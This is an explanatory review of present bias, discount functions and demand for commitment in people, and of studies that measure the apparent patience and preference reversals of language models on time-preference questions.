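# Present bias and demand for commitment in language models

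## Discounting, present bias and commitment in people

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, beyond any general impatience. A person with this bias may sincerely plan to wait for the larger of two rewards, then take the smaller one when it becomes available. Economists and psychologists have studied this pattern for decades, mostly by asking people about sums of money at different dates. They have also studied commitment, in which people who expect to change their minds remove or penalise the tempting option in advance. Researchers now ask large language models the same questions. Interpreting the models' answers depends on what the questions measure in people, which is less settled than textbooks suggest.

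### Three discount formulas

The standard time-preference question offers a smaller-sooner reward against a larger-later one: $100 today, say, or $110 next month. To make sense of the answers, economists assume a discount function, which shrinks the value of a reward according to how long the chooser has to wait for it. In the early 1980s almost all of them used the exponential function that Paul Samuelson had proposed in 1937. A reward of x dollars at a delay of d periods then has the present value

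V = x · δ^d

where delta (δ) is the discount factor, normally a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a monthly delta of 0.9 values next month's $110 at $99 and takes the $100. If both payments move a year further off, their values fall to $28.2 for the smaller and $28.0 for the larger. The order stays the same, because both have lost the same proportion. This person is very impatient, since she gives up a 10% return to avoid one month's wait, but her impatience is steady and the mere passage of time never upsets her plans. As Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, show in their review of the field, no other discount function that depends on delay alone has this property.

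Experiments with animals, and later with people, pointed to a curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens. The simplest version is the hyperbola

V = x / (1 + kd)

in which k is the discount rate and a higher k means less patience. The size of k depends on the unit of time (0.2 per month is about 0.0066 per day), so published values are comparable only after conversion. With k at 0.2 per month, next month's $110 is worth $91.7 and the immediate $100 wins. With both payments a year further off, the $110 wins, by $30.6 to $29.4. The ranking flips when the earlier payment is five months away.

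The beta-delta model gets a similar effect from simpler algebra. An immediate reward counts in full, and every later one carries an extra factor beta (β) on top of ordinary discounting:

V = x if d = 0, and V = β · δ^d · x if d > 0

A beta of 1 reduces the formula to exponential discounting, and a beta below 1 produces present bias. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson took the formula from a 1968 model of altruism between generations and applied it to the conflict between one person's present and future wishes.

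| Discount function | $100 today or $110 in a month | $100 in 12 months or $110 in 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 a month | 100 against 99 | 28.2 against 28.0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 a month | 100 against 91.7 | 29.4 against 30.6 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.8 and δ = 1 | 100 against 88 | 80 against 88 |

All these sums treat twice the money as twice as good. That is a simplification, though a tolerable one for amounts this small.

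### The plan, the change of mind and the price of preventing it

The chooser in the bottom row of the table has a delta of 1, which means she has no ordinary impatience, so any mistake she makes comes from beta. She prefers $100 today to $110 next month, because they are worth 100 and 88 to her. If the same choice is a year away, the sums are worth 80 and 88 to her, so she plans to wait for the $110. When the year has passed, she has learned nothing new and her circumstances are the same, but the $100 is now immediate and counts in full. The sums are again worth 100 and 88, so she takes the $100 instead of waiting as she had planned.

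The same beta applies to unpleasant tasks. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a choice between seven hours of tedious work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, our chooser discounts both, to 5.6 and 6.4, and picks the seven hours. On 1 April, she no longer discounts the seven hours, so she compares 7 with 6.4 and puts the work off.

Whether she tries to prevent this depends on whether she foresees it. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person naive if she believes that her future preferences will match her present ones, and sophisticated if she knows exactly how they will differ. Suppose someone offers today to remove the early $100 from next year's choice. A naive chooser would pay nothing for this, because she expects to wait for the $110, worth $88 to her now, whether or not the $100 is available. A sophisticated chooser with the same preferences expects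 to take the $100, which is worth only $80 to her now. Removing that option would ensure she gets the $110, so she would pay up to $8 today, or up to $10 if the payment were due in a year, because she discounts the payment too.

When the day comes, however, she would pay up to $12 to have the $100 back, so a restriction that she can cancel for less than that is worth little to her. A penalty can work in place of removing the option outright. If the fee for taking the early money is above $12, she will prefer to wait on the day and so never pay it. Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, prove that penalties are at least as effective as prohibitions in tasks with many steps, and they construct fee schedules under which the threat of a fee is enough to keep the person to her plan.

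People sometimes want to restrict their own future choices. Cohen and colleagues quote David Hume, who in 1738 described his resolutions weakening as the moment approached and looked for a way to "impose a restraint upon myself". The economist Robert Strotz, whom Laibson quotes, took his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though he lost interest by doing so. A time-consistent person has no such reason to pay for fewer options, so economists treat paying for commitment as strong evidence of time inconsistency.

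A refusal is much harder to interpret. At a price of $9, even the fully sophisticated chooser declines. Someone who might urgently need $100 next year may also decline, to keep the option open. So may someone who only partly foresees her own bias. The early $100 tempts only a person whose beta is below 100/110, or about 0.91, so a chooser whose beta is really 0.8 but who expects it to be 0.95 next year sees no need to commit. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that commitment has value when the chooser at least partly understands her inconsistency, the device costs little, and the future holds little uncertainty that a contract cannot cover.

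Foresight can make matters worse when the chooser has no means of commitment. Suppose she can take $100 now, $115 next month or $140 the month after. If she is naive, she compares 100 with 0.8 × 140 = 112 and waits. A month later she compares 115 with 112 and takes the $115. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this, values waiting at only 0.8 × 115 = 92, and takes the $100 at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this effect, in which expecting to give in later becomes a reason to give in now, unwinding. When the choice is about when to bear a cost, foresight tends to help, because the chooser no longer puts off work in the false belief that she will do it tomorrow. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove a version of this contrast for general multi-step problems. A sophisticated planner's cost is at most 1/β times the minimum,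 or 1.25 times here, while a naive planner's can be exponentially higher. When the aim is to collect rewards, the sophisticated planner is the one who can do exponentially badly. Taking a reward early is therefore poor evidence that the chooser lacks foresight.

To solve such problems, economists treat the person as a succession of selves, each in charge for one period. This is a method of calculation and doesn't assume that two systems compete at the same moment. Other theories do assume such a competition, with a patient planner and a short-sighted doer sharing control. Still others assume a single consistent self who finds it unpleasant to resist temptation and so prefers fewer options. According to Cohen and colleagues, all of these theories predict preference reversals and commitment, and they are hard to tell apart using only data on choices. Internal conflict, meaning two evaluations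 that rank the same options differently and compete to decide the choice, therefore remains a hypothesis even when a person both reverses a preference and pays to be restrained.

### Impatience, reversal and inconsistency

People use "weak will" to describe impatience, preference reversals and time inconsistency, which need different evidence. One question is enough to detect impatience. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 next month is impatient in that choice, but we can't infer anything about the shape of their discount curve from it. Detecting a preference reversal takes two questions, which an experimenter can ask in one sitting. The first offers $100 today or $110 next month, and the second offers $100 in twelve months or $110 in thirteen. Detecting time inconsistency requires the same person to choose on two different dates between the same payments on the same calendar days.

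Many studies ask only the two questions in one sitting and infer the inconsistency. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, states the assumption behind this inference. He calls preferences stationary if delaying both rewards equally never changes which one is preferred, which rules out reversals. They are time-invariant if the chooser would answer "now or in a week" the same way whenever the experimenter asked. They are time-consistent if the ranking of two dated payments doesn't change as the dates approach. Any two of these properties imply the third. A reversal therefore implies inconsistency only for people whose preferences are time-invariant, and few experiments had tested for time invariance.

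Halevy ran an experiment with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, first with the $100 available immediately and then with it four weeks away. Four weeks later they made the second choice again, now with that $100 immediate. He held the sessions in compulsory tutorials so that collecting a later payment required no extra trip. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 61 were time-inconsistent. A test using only the first day's answers would have missed 25 of them, because they showed no reversal that day. It would also have wrongly flagged 15 of the 51 students whose two first-day answers differed, because those 15 later stuck to their original ranking. Only 22 of the 51 were more impatient when the $100 was immediate.

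Distrust can produce a reversal without any inconsistency. Dean (2022), in *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture slides, works through the case of a payer who is sure to hand over money today but may forget a later payment. If the chance that the payer remembers is 80%, a perfectly patient person has the same values as in our example: 100 against 88 for the choice now, and 80 against 88 for the choice about next year. If the payer then turns up with the money as promised, her doubts may vanish, and she waits for the $110 as planned. She has no self-control problem and no use for commitment. Tight finances can also be mistaken for present bias, because someone with a bill due today will take the $100 whatever her beta.

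Observing choices at two dates gives better evidence but is still imperfect, because the person may have learned something in between. Dean gives the example of a person who picks a snack in advance. On an ordinary day, an apple is worth 1 to her and chocolate −1. On a day when she craves sugar, the apple is worth 0 and the chocolate 1. If both kinds of day are equally likely, the apple has the higher expected value, so she always orders it in advance. When the day comes, she switches to chocolate half the time and never switches the other way, even though she has no present bias.

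Cohen and colleagues describe one of the best-known results in the field, an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen. People chose an unhealthy snack 51% of the time when choosing a week ahead, and 83% of the time when the experimenters let them choose again at the moment of eating. They didn't know they would get a second choice, so they couldn't have planned around it. The increase is large and present bias predicts it, but fluctuating appetites could account for some of it.

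### Money, food and effort

The example so far has used money because most studies do. More than 60% of the empirical papers that Cohen and colleagues surveyed asked people to choose between money earlier and money later. Cohen and colleagues doubt that such questions measure discounting as the theory defines it, because the theory applies to experiences such as pleasure and effort, and people need not spend a payment on the day it arrives. A return of 10% in a month is far above ordinary interest rates. Someone who can borrow at a lower rate than that should take the $110 whatever her beta, and borrow against it if she wants to spend today. Her answers would then reflect the interest rate she faces rather than her present bias.

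Some evidence fits this view. Dean reproduces estimates from an experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger, who had people divide both money and tedious work, transcribing Greek letters and playing partial games of Tetris, between dates. Beta was 0.974 or 0.988 for money, depending on the data included, and 0.888 for work. Dean adds that studies generally find little present bias for money when they account for trust and the trouble of collecting payments. A study in urban Mali, where surveyors visited households every week, found none. Halevy is less persuaded by the contrast between money and effort, because participants made their first decisions about work in the laboratory and the later ones online.

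The clearest evidence against the borrowing argument, which predicts no present bias for money, comes from *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2022). They asked 697 students at four high schools in Guiyang, China, to divide rewards between two dates three weeks apart. The rewards were money, a healthy snack such as almonds and an unhealthy one such as Skittles. Each student decided a week before the earlier date and again on the day itself, so the researchers could test directly whether choices changed over time. None of the students dropped out. The estimates of beta were 0.66 for money, 0.70 for the healthy snack and 0.72 for the unhealthy one, so present bias was strongest for money.

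A different statistical method, applied to the same choices, gives a beta between 0.85 and 0.89. The median student allocated only about 4 percentage points more of the money, and 2 points more of the food, to the earlier date when that date was today. Cheung and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier work partly to the participants. University students who sign up for a laboratory session and arrive on time have already shown self-control, whereas these teenagers, from fairly poor backgrounds, were in class anyway. This is plausible, although the Mali result shows that low income alone does not produce the effect.

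There is no single human value of beta to use as a benchmark. Human estimates for money include both 0.66 and 0.97, and a language model with no present bias over money would resemble many human samples.

### Putting the questions to a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To run an experiment, a researcher writes the choice between $100 and $110 into a prompt and records the reply.

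A language model can reply differently to the same prompt because its replies are chosen partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Researchers therefore send a prompt many times and report shares, such as 70 replies out of 100 for the larger reward. That share describes one model's uncertainty under one wording, unlike a survey result showing that 70 out of 100 people are patient, and it may shift if the options are reordered. At a temperature of zero the replies hardly vary, so the model seems to have a firm preference even when the two options were almost equally likely.

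A model also keeps no memory between calls. Each call starts from the same fixed network and whatever text the researcher supplies, and chat products that seem to remember a user put earlier messages or stored notes in the prompt. A fixed model that receives the same question afresh next month will give the same spread of answers, so time invariance, which Halevy found missing in many students, holds almost by construction. On his argument, a reversal between two fresh calls would then imply inconsistency, but only in a weak sense, because no plan carries over from the first call for the model to abandon.

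To create a plan, the researcher has to put the earlier exchange into the prompt and add that a year has passed. The year passes only in the text, so no appetite has built up and no bill has come due. The model can also see its earlier answer. Halevy withheld his students' first choices from them in the second session because seeing them might have prompted the students to be consistent. The money is usually hypothetical as well.

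Finally, it matters which stage of training produced the answer. A model first learns to predict text from a vast collection that includes people's accounts of their own impulsiveness, financial advice, and economics textbooks containing this question. At this stage it continues a document in a likely way, so it may reproduce present bias because people write about it. Post-training then uses example answers and ratings of the model's replies to shape it into an assistant. When asked about $100 and $110, an assistant may work out the return and recommend waiting, as a financial adviser would. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the calculation easier. Both possibilities matter for the homo silicus proposal, which is to study simulated people in place of real ones. Where a developer releases a model both before and after post-training, researchers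 can put the same questions to each version to see at which stage a pattern appears.

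## Money now or later: how patient models appear

Early studies that estimated discount rates from models' answers to time-preference questions found models less patient than people, but a more recent study found them more patient. The later study tested newer models, but it also used different prompts, delays and human comparison groups.

### Early results: less patient than people

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, wanted to know whether market researchers could survey a language model instead of consumers. They told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a survey participant "paid in tokens" and to answer with only the number of an option. The sooner option was always 1,000 tokens in one month. The later option came 1 to 36 months after that and added interest at an annual rate of 5% to 200%. They listed each option first in half the trials because GPT models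 tend to pick the first one listed.

GPT-3.5 took the later reward 22% of the time, and the interest rate made almost no difference. It was about as likely to wait an extra year for 1,050 tokens as for 3,000. When both payments fell on the same date, its choices did depend on the amounts. Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, because GPT-3.5 in effect gave priority to the earlier date and used the amounts only to break ties. No ordinary discount function describes these choices, since any such function would favor the later reward if it were large enough.

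GPT-4 took the later reward even less often, 16% of the time, but it did so more often as the interest rate rose, so Goli and Singh could fit an exponential discount function to its choices. When they replaced tokens with US dollars, the estimated discount rate was 119% a year, so GPT-4 needed about $2,190 in thirteen months to give up $1,000 in one month. The comparable human studies they cite found rates of 4% to 30% in dollars. In Danish kroner, the human rates were 25% and 28%, and GPT-4's was 129%. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step before choosing raised its share of later rewards to 34.5%, but it was still less patient than people.

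The experiment also covered 22 languages. German speakers can say "I go to the cinema tomorrow", whereas English normally requires "will" or "going to". Earlier research had linked the German pattern to more saving and planning among speakers. GPT-4 was also more patient in languages with this pattern. Its annual discount rate was between 172% and 195% in the ten languages that resemble German, and between 195% and 221% in the other twelve. With step-by-step reasoning, the two ranges overlapped. Individual languages differed far more, from 5% later choices in Russian to 29% in Malay, and their order changed with the model and the prompt, which is hard to explain if grammar is the main cause.

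GPT-3.5 looked patient on a different task. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, asked it to divide 100 points between a payment today and a payment in one month. Each of the 25 questions used different exchange rates between points and money for the two dates. They ran the series 100 times and gave the same tasks to a sample of Americans. By their estimates, GPT-3.5 put a weight of 0.504 on today's payment and 0.496 on the later one, while people put 0.513 and 0.487. The later payment therefore had 98% of the weight of the immediate one for GPT-3.5 and 95% for people.

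This small difference may have little to do with time. GPT-3.5 also divided points between two risky assets, between itself and a stranger, and between meat and tomatoes, and in every case the two weights were almost equal. The model may have started from an even split and leaned towards whatever was cheaper. In the original task, the correlation between the relative price of the two payments and the relative amounts it chose was −0.97, so it bought much less of whichever payment cost more. When Chen and colleagues offered eleven ready-made splits instead, the correlation weakened to −0.50. When they stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, it fell to almost nothing (−0.12), although the available splits were identical. GPT-3.5, which ignored amounts in Goli and Singh's two-option questions, could therefore respond to them closely in one format and hardly at all in another.

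*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) tested the longest delays. The researchers offered nine models a choice between $1,000 at a future date, from one month to 50 years away, and a sum between $0 and $1,000 now. They sent each of 217 combinations 100 times, found the immediate sum at which a model switched from one option to the other, and fitted a hyperbola to these points.

Ross and colleagues first checked that each model valued the $1,000 less as the delay grew and always chose some money over none. Six of the nine models failed. Four of those, including GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, sometimes took $0 now over a positive sum later, which impatience cannot justify. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro passed, and all three discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 study by Howard Rachlin and colleagues, whose design Ross and colleagues had followed. A hyperbolic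 discount curve fitted both GPT-4 models closely but accounted for only 57% of the variation in Gemini's answers, so a single discount rate describes Gemini poorly.

### Later results: more patient than people

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 right now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and to explain their reasoning. They raised the later sum in small steps, from $101 to $120 in the one-year version, and asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time. They then searched for the annual interest rate that best predicted each model's choices.

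For the 16 models, released between 2024 and late 2025, these rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a rate of 6.8%, so it would typically tell the user to wait a year for anything above about $107. The largest sums offered were too small to measure steep discounting, since a chooser who wanted 30% a year would have taken the $100 in every one-year question. But most models switched from the $100 to the later sum within the range offered, and fairly sharply, so this limit does not explain their low rates.

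Fish and colleagues did not test people, but their models' discount rates are lower than most of the human rates that Goli and Singh cite, and close to ordinary returns on savings and investments. Cohen and colleagues' borrowing argument, that answers about money reflect market interest rates, therefore fits these models better than most human samples.

A direct comparison with people comes from Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They used a 27-item questionnaire that Kirby and colleagues had developed and given to heroin users and to people who did not use drugs. One item offers $55 today or $75 in 61 days. The two options are worth the same to someone whose hyperbolic discount rate is

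k = (75/55 − 1) / 61 ≈ 0.006 per day

so waiting suggests a lower k and taking the $55 a higher one. The other items have different break-even rates, and the respondent's score is the k that agrees with the most answers.

Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, all had a k of 0.0016. The even smaller Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025. The people without a drug habit in Kirby's study had a k of about 0.013. At a k of 0.0016, the delayed $75 is worth 75 / (1 + 0.0016 × 61), or about $68, so a model with that k picks it over the $55. At a k of 0.013 it is worth about $42, so a person with that k takes the $55.

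The two Qwen models had answered as "a 35-year-old adult with a stable job and average finances". Rios-Sialer and colleagues then gave them the persona of a 36-year-old who had used heroin for about eight years and was in outpatient treatment, details that match the average participant in Kirby's heroin group. This raised k about 1.6 times, from 0.0025 to 0.0041 in the smaller model and from 0.0016 to 0.0025 in the larger. The heroin users in Kirby's study had a k of 0.025, about twice that of the comparison group, who had never used heroin. The persona therefore raised the models' k by nearly the same proportion as the difference between the human groups, but both models remained far more patient than the comparison group.

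The persona result rests on little data. The questionnaire has only 27 items and a limited set of possible scores, so one or two changed answers may move a model to the next score. The researchers also ran the Qwen models at a setting that always gives the same reply, so there are no repeated trials to show how much scores vary by chance. When they let Qwen3-8B reason before answering, the effect reversed. In the role of the heroin user, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 items and wrote about recovery and better habits. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 at once. Its willingness to wait looks like part of a story about someone in treatment.

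The low scores depend on the method. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also kept each item's immediate sum and delay fixed, and varied the later sum until the model changed its answer. For the item above, they would look for the smallest sum in 61 days that the model would choose over $55. With this method, Qwen3-4B, which had scored 0.0025 on the original questionnaire, had a median k of 0.018, higher than the human comparison group's. Qwen3-8B had a median of 0.057, though the search found no switching point on 19 of the 27 items.

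A crude rule could produce both results. Suppose a model waits whenever the later sum is at least 30% larger, whatever the delay. Its switching point implies a k of 0.043 for a delay of one week and 0.0019 for a delay of 160 days. The questionnaire would still give this model a single k, although the delay has no effect on the model's choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not test this rule, but they found that the Qwen models' implied rates varied enormously between items, and concluded that the models have no stable preference of the kind a discount function describes.

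### The human yardstick

Some of the published rates are percentages per year and others are values of k per day. Over two months, a k of 0.0016 discounts much more steeply than an annual rate of 6.8%, even though the number is smaller. The table therefore applies each estimate to the same $75 received in 61 days.

| Chooser | Published estimate | Value today of $75 in 61 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, choosing for a user | 6.8% a year | $74 |
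| People in a Danish study | 28% a year | $72 |
| Claude and Gemini, Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.0016 a day | $68 |
| GPT-4 in 2023, questions in dollars | 119% a year | $66 |
| Qwen3-4B, Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.0025 a day | $65 |
| Kirby's human comparison group | k = 0.013 a day | $42 |

On these figures, only Kirby's human group would take the $55 today. Goli and Singh found GPT-4 far less patient than people, but here it is about as patient as the models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found far more patient than people. The models' estimates are within $9 of one another, while the human estimates are $30 apart. Much of the apparent change from impatient to patient models therefore comes from the choice of human study used for comparison.

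The length of the delays explains part of the gap between the human studies. Under hyperbolic discounting, the interest rate a person demands falls as the delay grows. A k of 0.013 a day corresponds to a continuously compounded rate of about 350% a year over 61 days, 175% over one year, 64% over five years and 11% over fifty. GPT-4's exponential rate, also continuously compounded, is 78% a year at every delay. A person with this k would therefore look less patient than GPT-4 at delays shorter than about four years and more patient at longer ones. These are extrapolations, since Kirby's items have delays of days and months, but they show how a questionnaire with short delays can make people look impatient compared with a model.

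Differences in delay can't fully explain the gap between the estimates. Over three years, the longest delay Goli and Singh tested, a k of 0.013 still implies a discount rate of about 90% a year, three times the Danish estimate. The studies also differed in their participants, sums and methods of payment. Ross and colleagues compared models with people over matching delays and still found that the models discounted future money more steeply, so their result needs an explanation in the models or the prompts, not in the choice of human benchmark.

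### Newer models or different prompts

The best way to check whether newer models are more patient is to give old and new ones the same prompt, as Fish and colleagues did. OpenAI's rate fell from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 4.9% for GPT-5, and Anthropic's fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Google's rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These changes are a few percentage points each, whereas the difference between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o is more than a hundred percentage points. GPT-4o's training or the difference in prompts could explain that larger gap, but neither team tried the other's wording on the same model, so we can't tell which.

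Newer models seem more sensitive to the amounts. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. GPT-5.4 chose the later payment 62.5% of the time when it was $100,000, and every time when it was $300,000 or more. GPT-3.5 showed no such sensitivity in Goli and Singh's questions.

Even so, the order of the options can create a false impression of moderate patience. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year investment 62% of the time overall, averaging 100% when the prompt listed it second and 23% when the prompt listed it first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly, while the larger Claude Opus 4.7 was almost unaffected. Alternating the order, as most of these studies did, stops the bias from favouring one date, but the average can still reflect a habit of picking the second option rather than a preference about time. The reliability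 score that Fish and colleagues report offers some protection, because a model that chose only by position would score 0.5, and the models they tested scored between 0.75 and 0.98.

Choosing for a user probably matters as well. Claude's k of 0.0016 in the Kirby questionnaire is equivalent to about 56% a year over 61 days, while the Claude models that chose for a user had rates between 5% and 12% for delays of one and six months. The first task required a one-word answer and the second an explanation, so choosing for a user may not be the only cause of the difference. In Goli and Singh's experiment, writing out reasons doubled GPT-4's share of later rewards, although reasoning can have the opposite effect in other models. The closest evidence on the role itself comes from Ross and colleagues, who studied gambles rather than delays. GPT-4's attitude to losses shifted differently when it played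 a teenager or a pensioner than when it advised one. A direct test would give one model the same sums and delays, with and without a user to choose for.

Another possible explanation is that models recognise the questionnaire. Kirby's items are a standard instrument, and the training text probably includes both the items and typical human scores. A model that repeated those scores would have a k near 0.013, so recalling them doesn't explain why models scored so much lower. Recall could still help explain why the heroin persona raised k by roughly the right proportion. A model might also treat a familiar item as a test with a correct answer and therefore choose to wait. The Qwen models looked less patient once the researchers changed the sums, which fits this explanation but also fits the crude 30% rule. Testing models on new items with the same break-even rates as the originals would distinguish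 the two explanations. Ross and colleagues reworded the original human experiments for their prompts but still could not rule out that models had memorised the published results.

### What a payment means to a model

A person who answers a hypothetical question can at least imagine spending the money and living through the wait. A language model has nothing to spend money on. Its computation stops once it has answered, so it never receives the $55 today or the $75 in 61 days, and it doesn't wait. Its discount rate therefore can't measure how unpleasant it finds the delay, and must come from imitation, advice or arithmetic.

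Goli and Singh told GPT it would be "paid in tokens" to avoid differences in currency between languages, but a token is also the unit of text that a language model processes. This ambiguity can't explain all of GPT-4's impatience, because its discount rate was still 119% when they offered dollars. GPT also sometimes replied that it had no preferences. To prevent this, the researchers inserted a reply into the conversation in which the model agreed to take part, so their results describe what GPT chooses after that reply.

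GPT-4 explained its choices with reasons from human life. Goli and Singh sorted the words in its explanations into themes and found urgent needs, investment opportunities, and risk. Risk took up a larger share as the gap between the two payments grew. GPT-4 has no urgent needs, so any mention of them must describe the imagined participant. The homo silicus proposal requires the model to answer as such a participant, but the participant must also behave like real ones, and GPT-4's discount rates were several times too high.

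Giving the money to a user removes some of the difficulty, because a user can both spend and wait, but the experiment then measures how models choose for someone else. When Fish and colleagues told the 15 models they tested that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular interest rate, the models chose correctly between 94% and 100% of the time. The 6.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet is therefore best understood as its default for a user who has said nothing about her finances. In one of its 20 replies to the same question, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month because the payer might not pay, the user might forget to claim the money, and $5 was too little for the trouble. A perfectly patient person could give the same reasons, as in Dean's example of the forgetful payer.

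A high discount rate alone is not evidence of present bias. Goli and Singh placed the sooner payment a month away to keep present bias out of their estimates, so the 119% rate measures only impatience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues apply the term "present bias" to cases where Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasons and then chose $31 today over $620 in a week. That choice is extremely impatient, but the smaller sum in these items is always immediate, so they can't show whether the model would reverse its preference if both payments were delayed.

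## Preference reversals and the shape of the discount curve

Two research teams have asked language models the pair of questions that can reveal a preference reversal, and their results differ widely, even for the same model. Two other teams worked out discount curves from questions in which the smaller payment was always immediate. Some of those curves have the shape that present bias produces in people, but a model can produce the same shape by calculating simple interest.

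### The textbook question

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen classic questions from psychology and economics to twelve models. Only one is about time. It has two choices, the first between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and the second between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. A model that takes the $100 today but waits for the $110 in the second choice has reversed its preference. Each model answered the question 100 times.

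Among the four largest models, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed their preferences every time, Llama 3 70B did so 93 times, and GPT-4 never did.

Taking the $100 today is extremely impatient, because it means giving up an extra 10% to avoid a one-day wait. At 10% a day, compounded, one dollar would grow to more than a quadrillion dollars in a year. A hyperbolic discounter takes the $100 only if k is above 0.1 a day. The Claude and Gemini models that answered the Kirby questionnaire had a k of 0.0016 a day, about a sixtieth of that. The two studies may have used different versions of these models, but such a large gap suggests that something about this question produced the answer, rather than general impatience.

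One possible explanation is familiarity with the question. Bini and colleagues took it from a 2002 review of time discounting by Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, where it illustrates hyperbolic discounting. The review is among the best-known articles in the field, so the models' training text probably contains both the question and the typical human answer. The prompt also presents both choices together, with an instruction to treat them as completely separate. The model therefore has both in its input before it answers either, and the contrast between them makes the example recognisable.

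Another result in the same paper fits this explanation. On three questions about risk, Bini and colleagues gave the models a summary of the biases psychologists have found in people and told them to avoid those mistakes. Rational answers became about 29 percentage points less common than when the prompt only told the model to think like a rational investor. The researchers suspect that too much information made the answers worse. Describing a bias may also make a model more likely to reproduce it.

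The order of the options can't explain the reversals. The prompt always listed the $100 first, so a model with a habit of picking the first or the second option would have made the same choice both times. The models also weren't simply picking the first option and then the second, which is the pattern a reversal on the time question requires. On a two-part question about gains and losses, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the second option and then the first.

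All 100 replies from each model answered the same prompt, so they don't show whether it would reverse with other sums, delays or wordings.

### Human feedback and role priming

Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to the six questions about preferences, five of which concern risk. Claude 3 Opus mostly gave the typical human answer on four of them, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three and the older Claude 2 on one. But the larger and newer models made fewer of the usual human mistakes on ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability.

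Bini and colleagues conjecture about the cause of each trend. Developers increasingly train models on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of the models' replies, which may pass on human preferences. More data and computing power may help a model find the right answer when a question has one.

The study doesn't test the first conjecture, because all twelve models were trained with human feedback. One of them, GPT-4, never reversed its preference. It also isn't obvious that feedback would encourage reversals, since a person rating replies might well prefer one that recommends waiting a day for an extra $10.

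The researchers also tried role priming, or telling the model what kind of person to be. Adding one sentence that asked it to answer as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by 4.3 percentage points, averaged over the twelve models. Asking it to be an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points.

These averages combine the time question with the five about risk, so they don't show whether any model stopped reversing its preferences. There is also little reason to expect a large effect on the time question, because expected utility is a theory of choice under risk and doesn't specify a discount rate.

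The prompt asked each model to label its reasoning as intuitive or analytical. The rational-investor sentence made the analytical label 11 points more common, and answers with that label were 40 points more likely to be rational. The required format put the choice before the label, so the label may describe an answer the model had already given rather than the process that led to it. These results therefore may not show that deliberate calculation reduces bias.

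### A thousand versions of the question

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 1,000 test cases per bias to avoid relying on a single wording. GPT-4o wrote the details of each case to fit one of 200 management scenarios, such as a clinical operations manager deciding whether to continue a drug trial. For hyperbolic discounting, one version of each case offered a choice between a smaller immediate reward and a larger later one, and the other version moved both rewards far into the future. The model answered each version in a separate call and could reason freely before choosing a point on a seven-point scale.

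The results are much weaker than the reversals Bini and colleagues found. The average score was 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model leaned more towards the sooner reward when it was immediate. A program that answered at random scored zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which reversed 100 times out of 100 on the textbook question, scored only 0.15.

A positive score doesn't require a reversal. In its most common form, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. Suppose 1 on the scale means a strong preference for the later reward and 7 a strong preference for the sooner one. A model that answers 3 when the sooner reward is immediate and 2 when it is distant scores (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33, although it prefers to wait both times. A model that reverses completely, from 7 to 1, scores 0.86. An average of 0.24 could therefore come from a few complete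 reversals or from many small shifts.

The scores also don't show the bias growing steadily as models improve. Microsoft's Phi-3.5, one of the smallest models in the study, had by far the highest score, at 0.80. GPT-3.5 scored 0.39, GPT-4o 0.22 and GPT-4o mini 0.03. Only Meta's models roughly follow the trend that Bini and colleagues describe, with scores between 0.00 and 0.14 for the three smallest and about 0.4 for the two largest. The model that scored 0.00 has one billion parameters and failed to choose an option in a third of the test cases across all 30 biases, so its score may reflect poor comprehension rather than consistent preferences.

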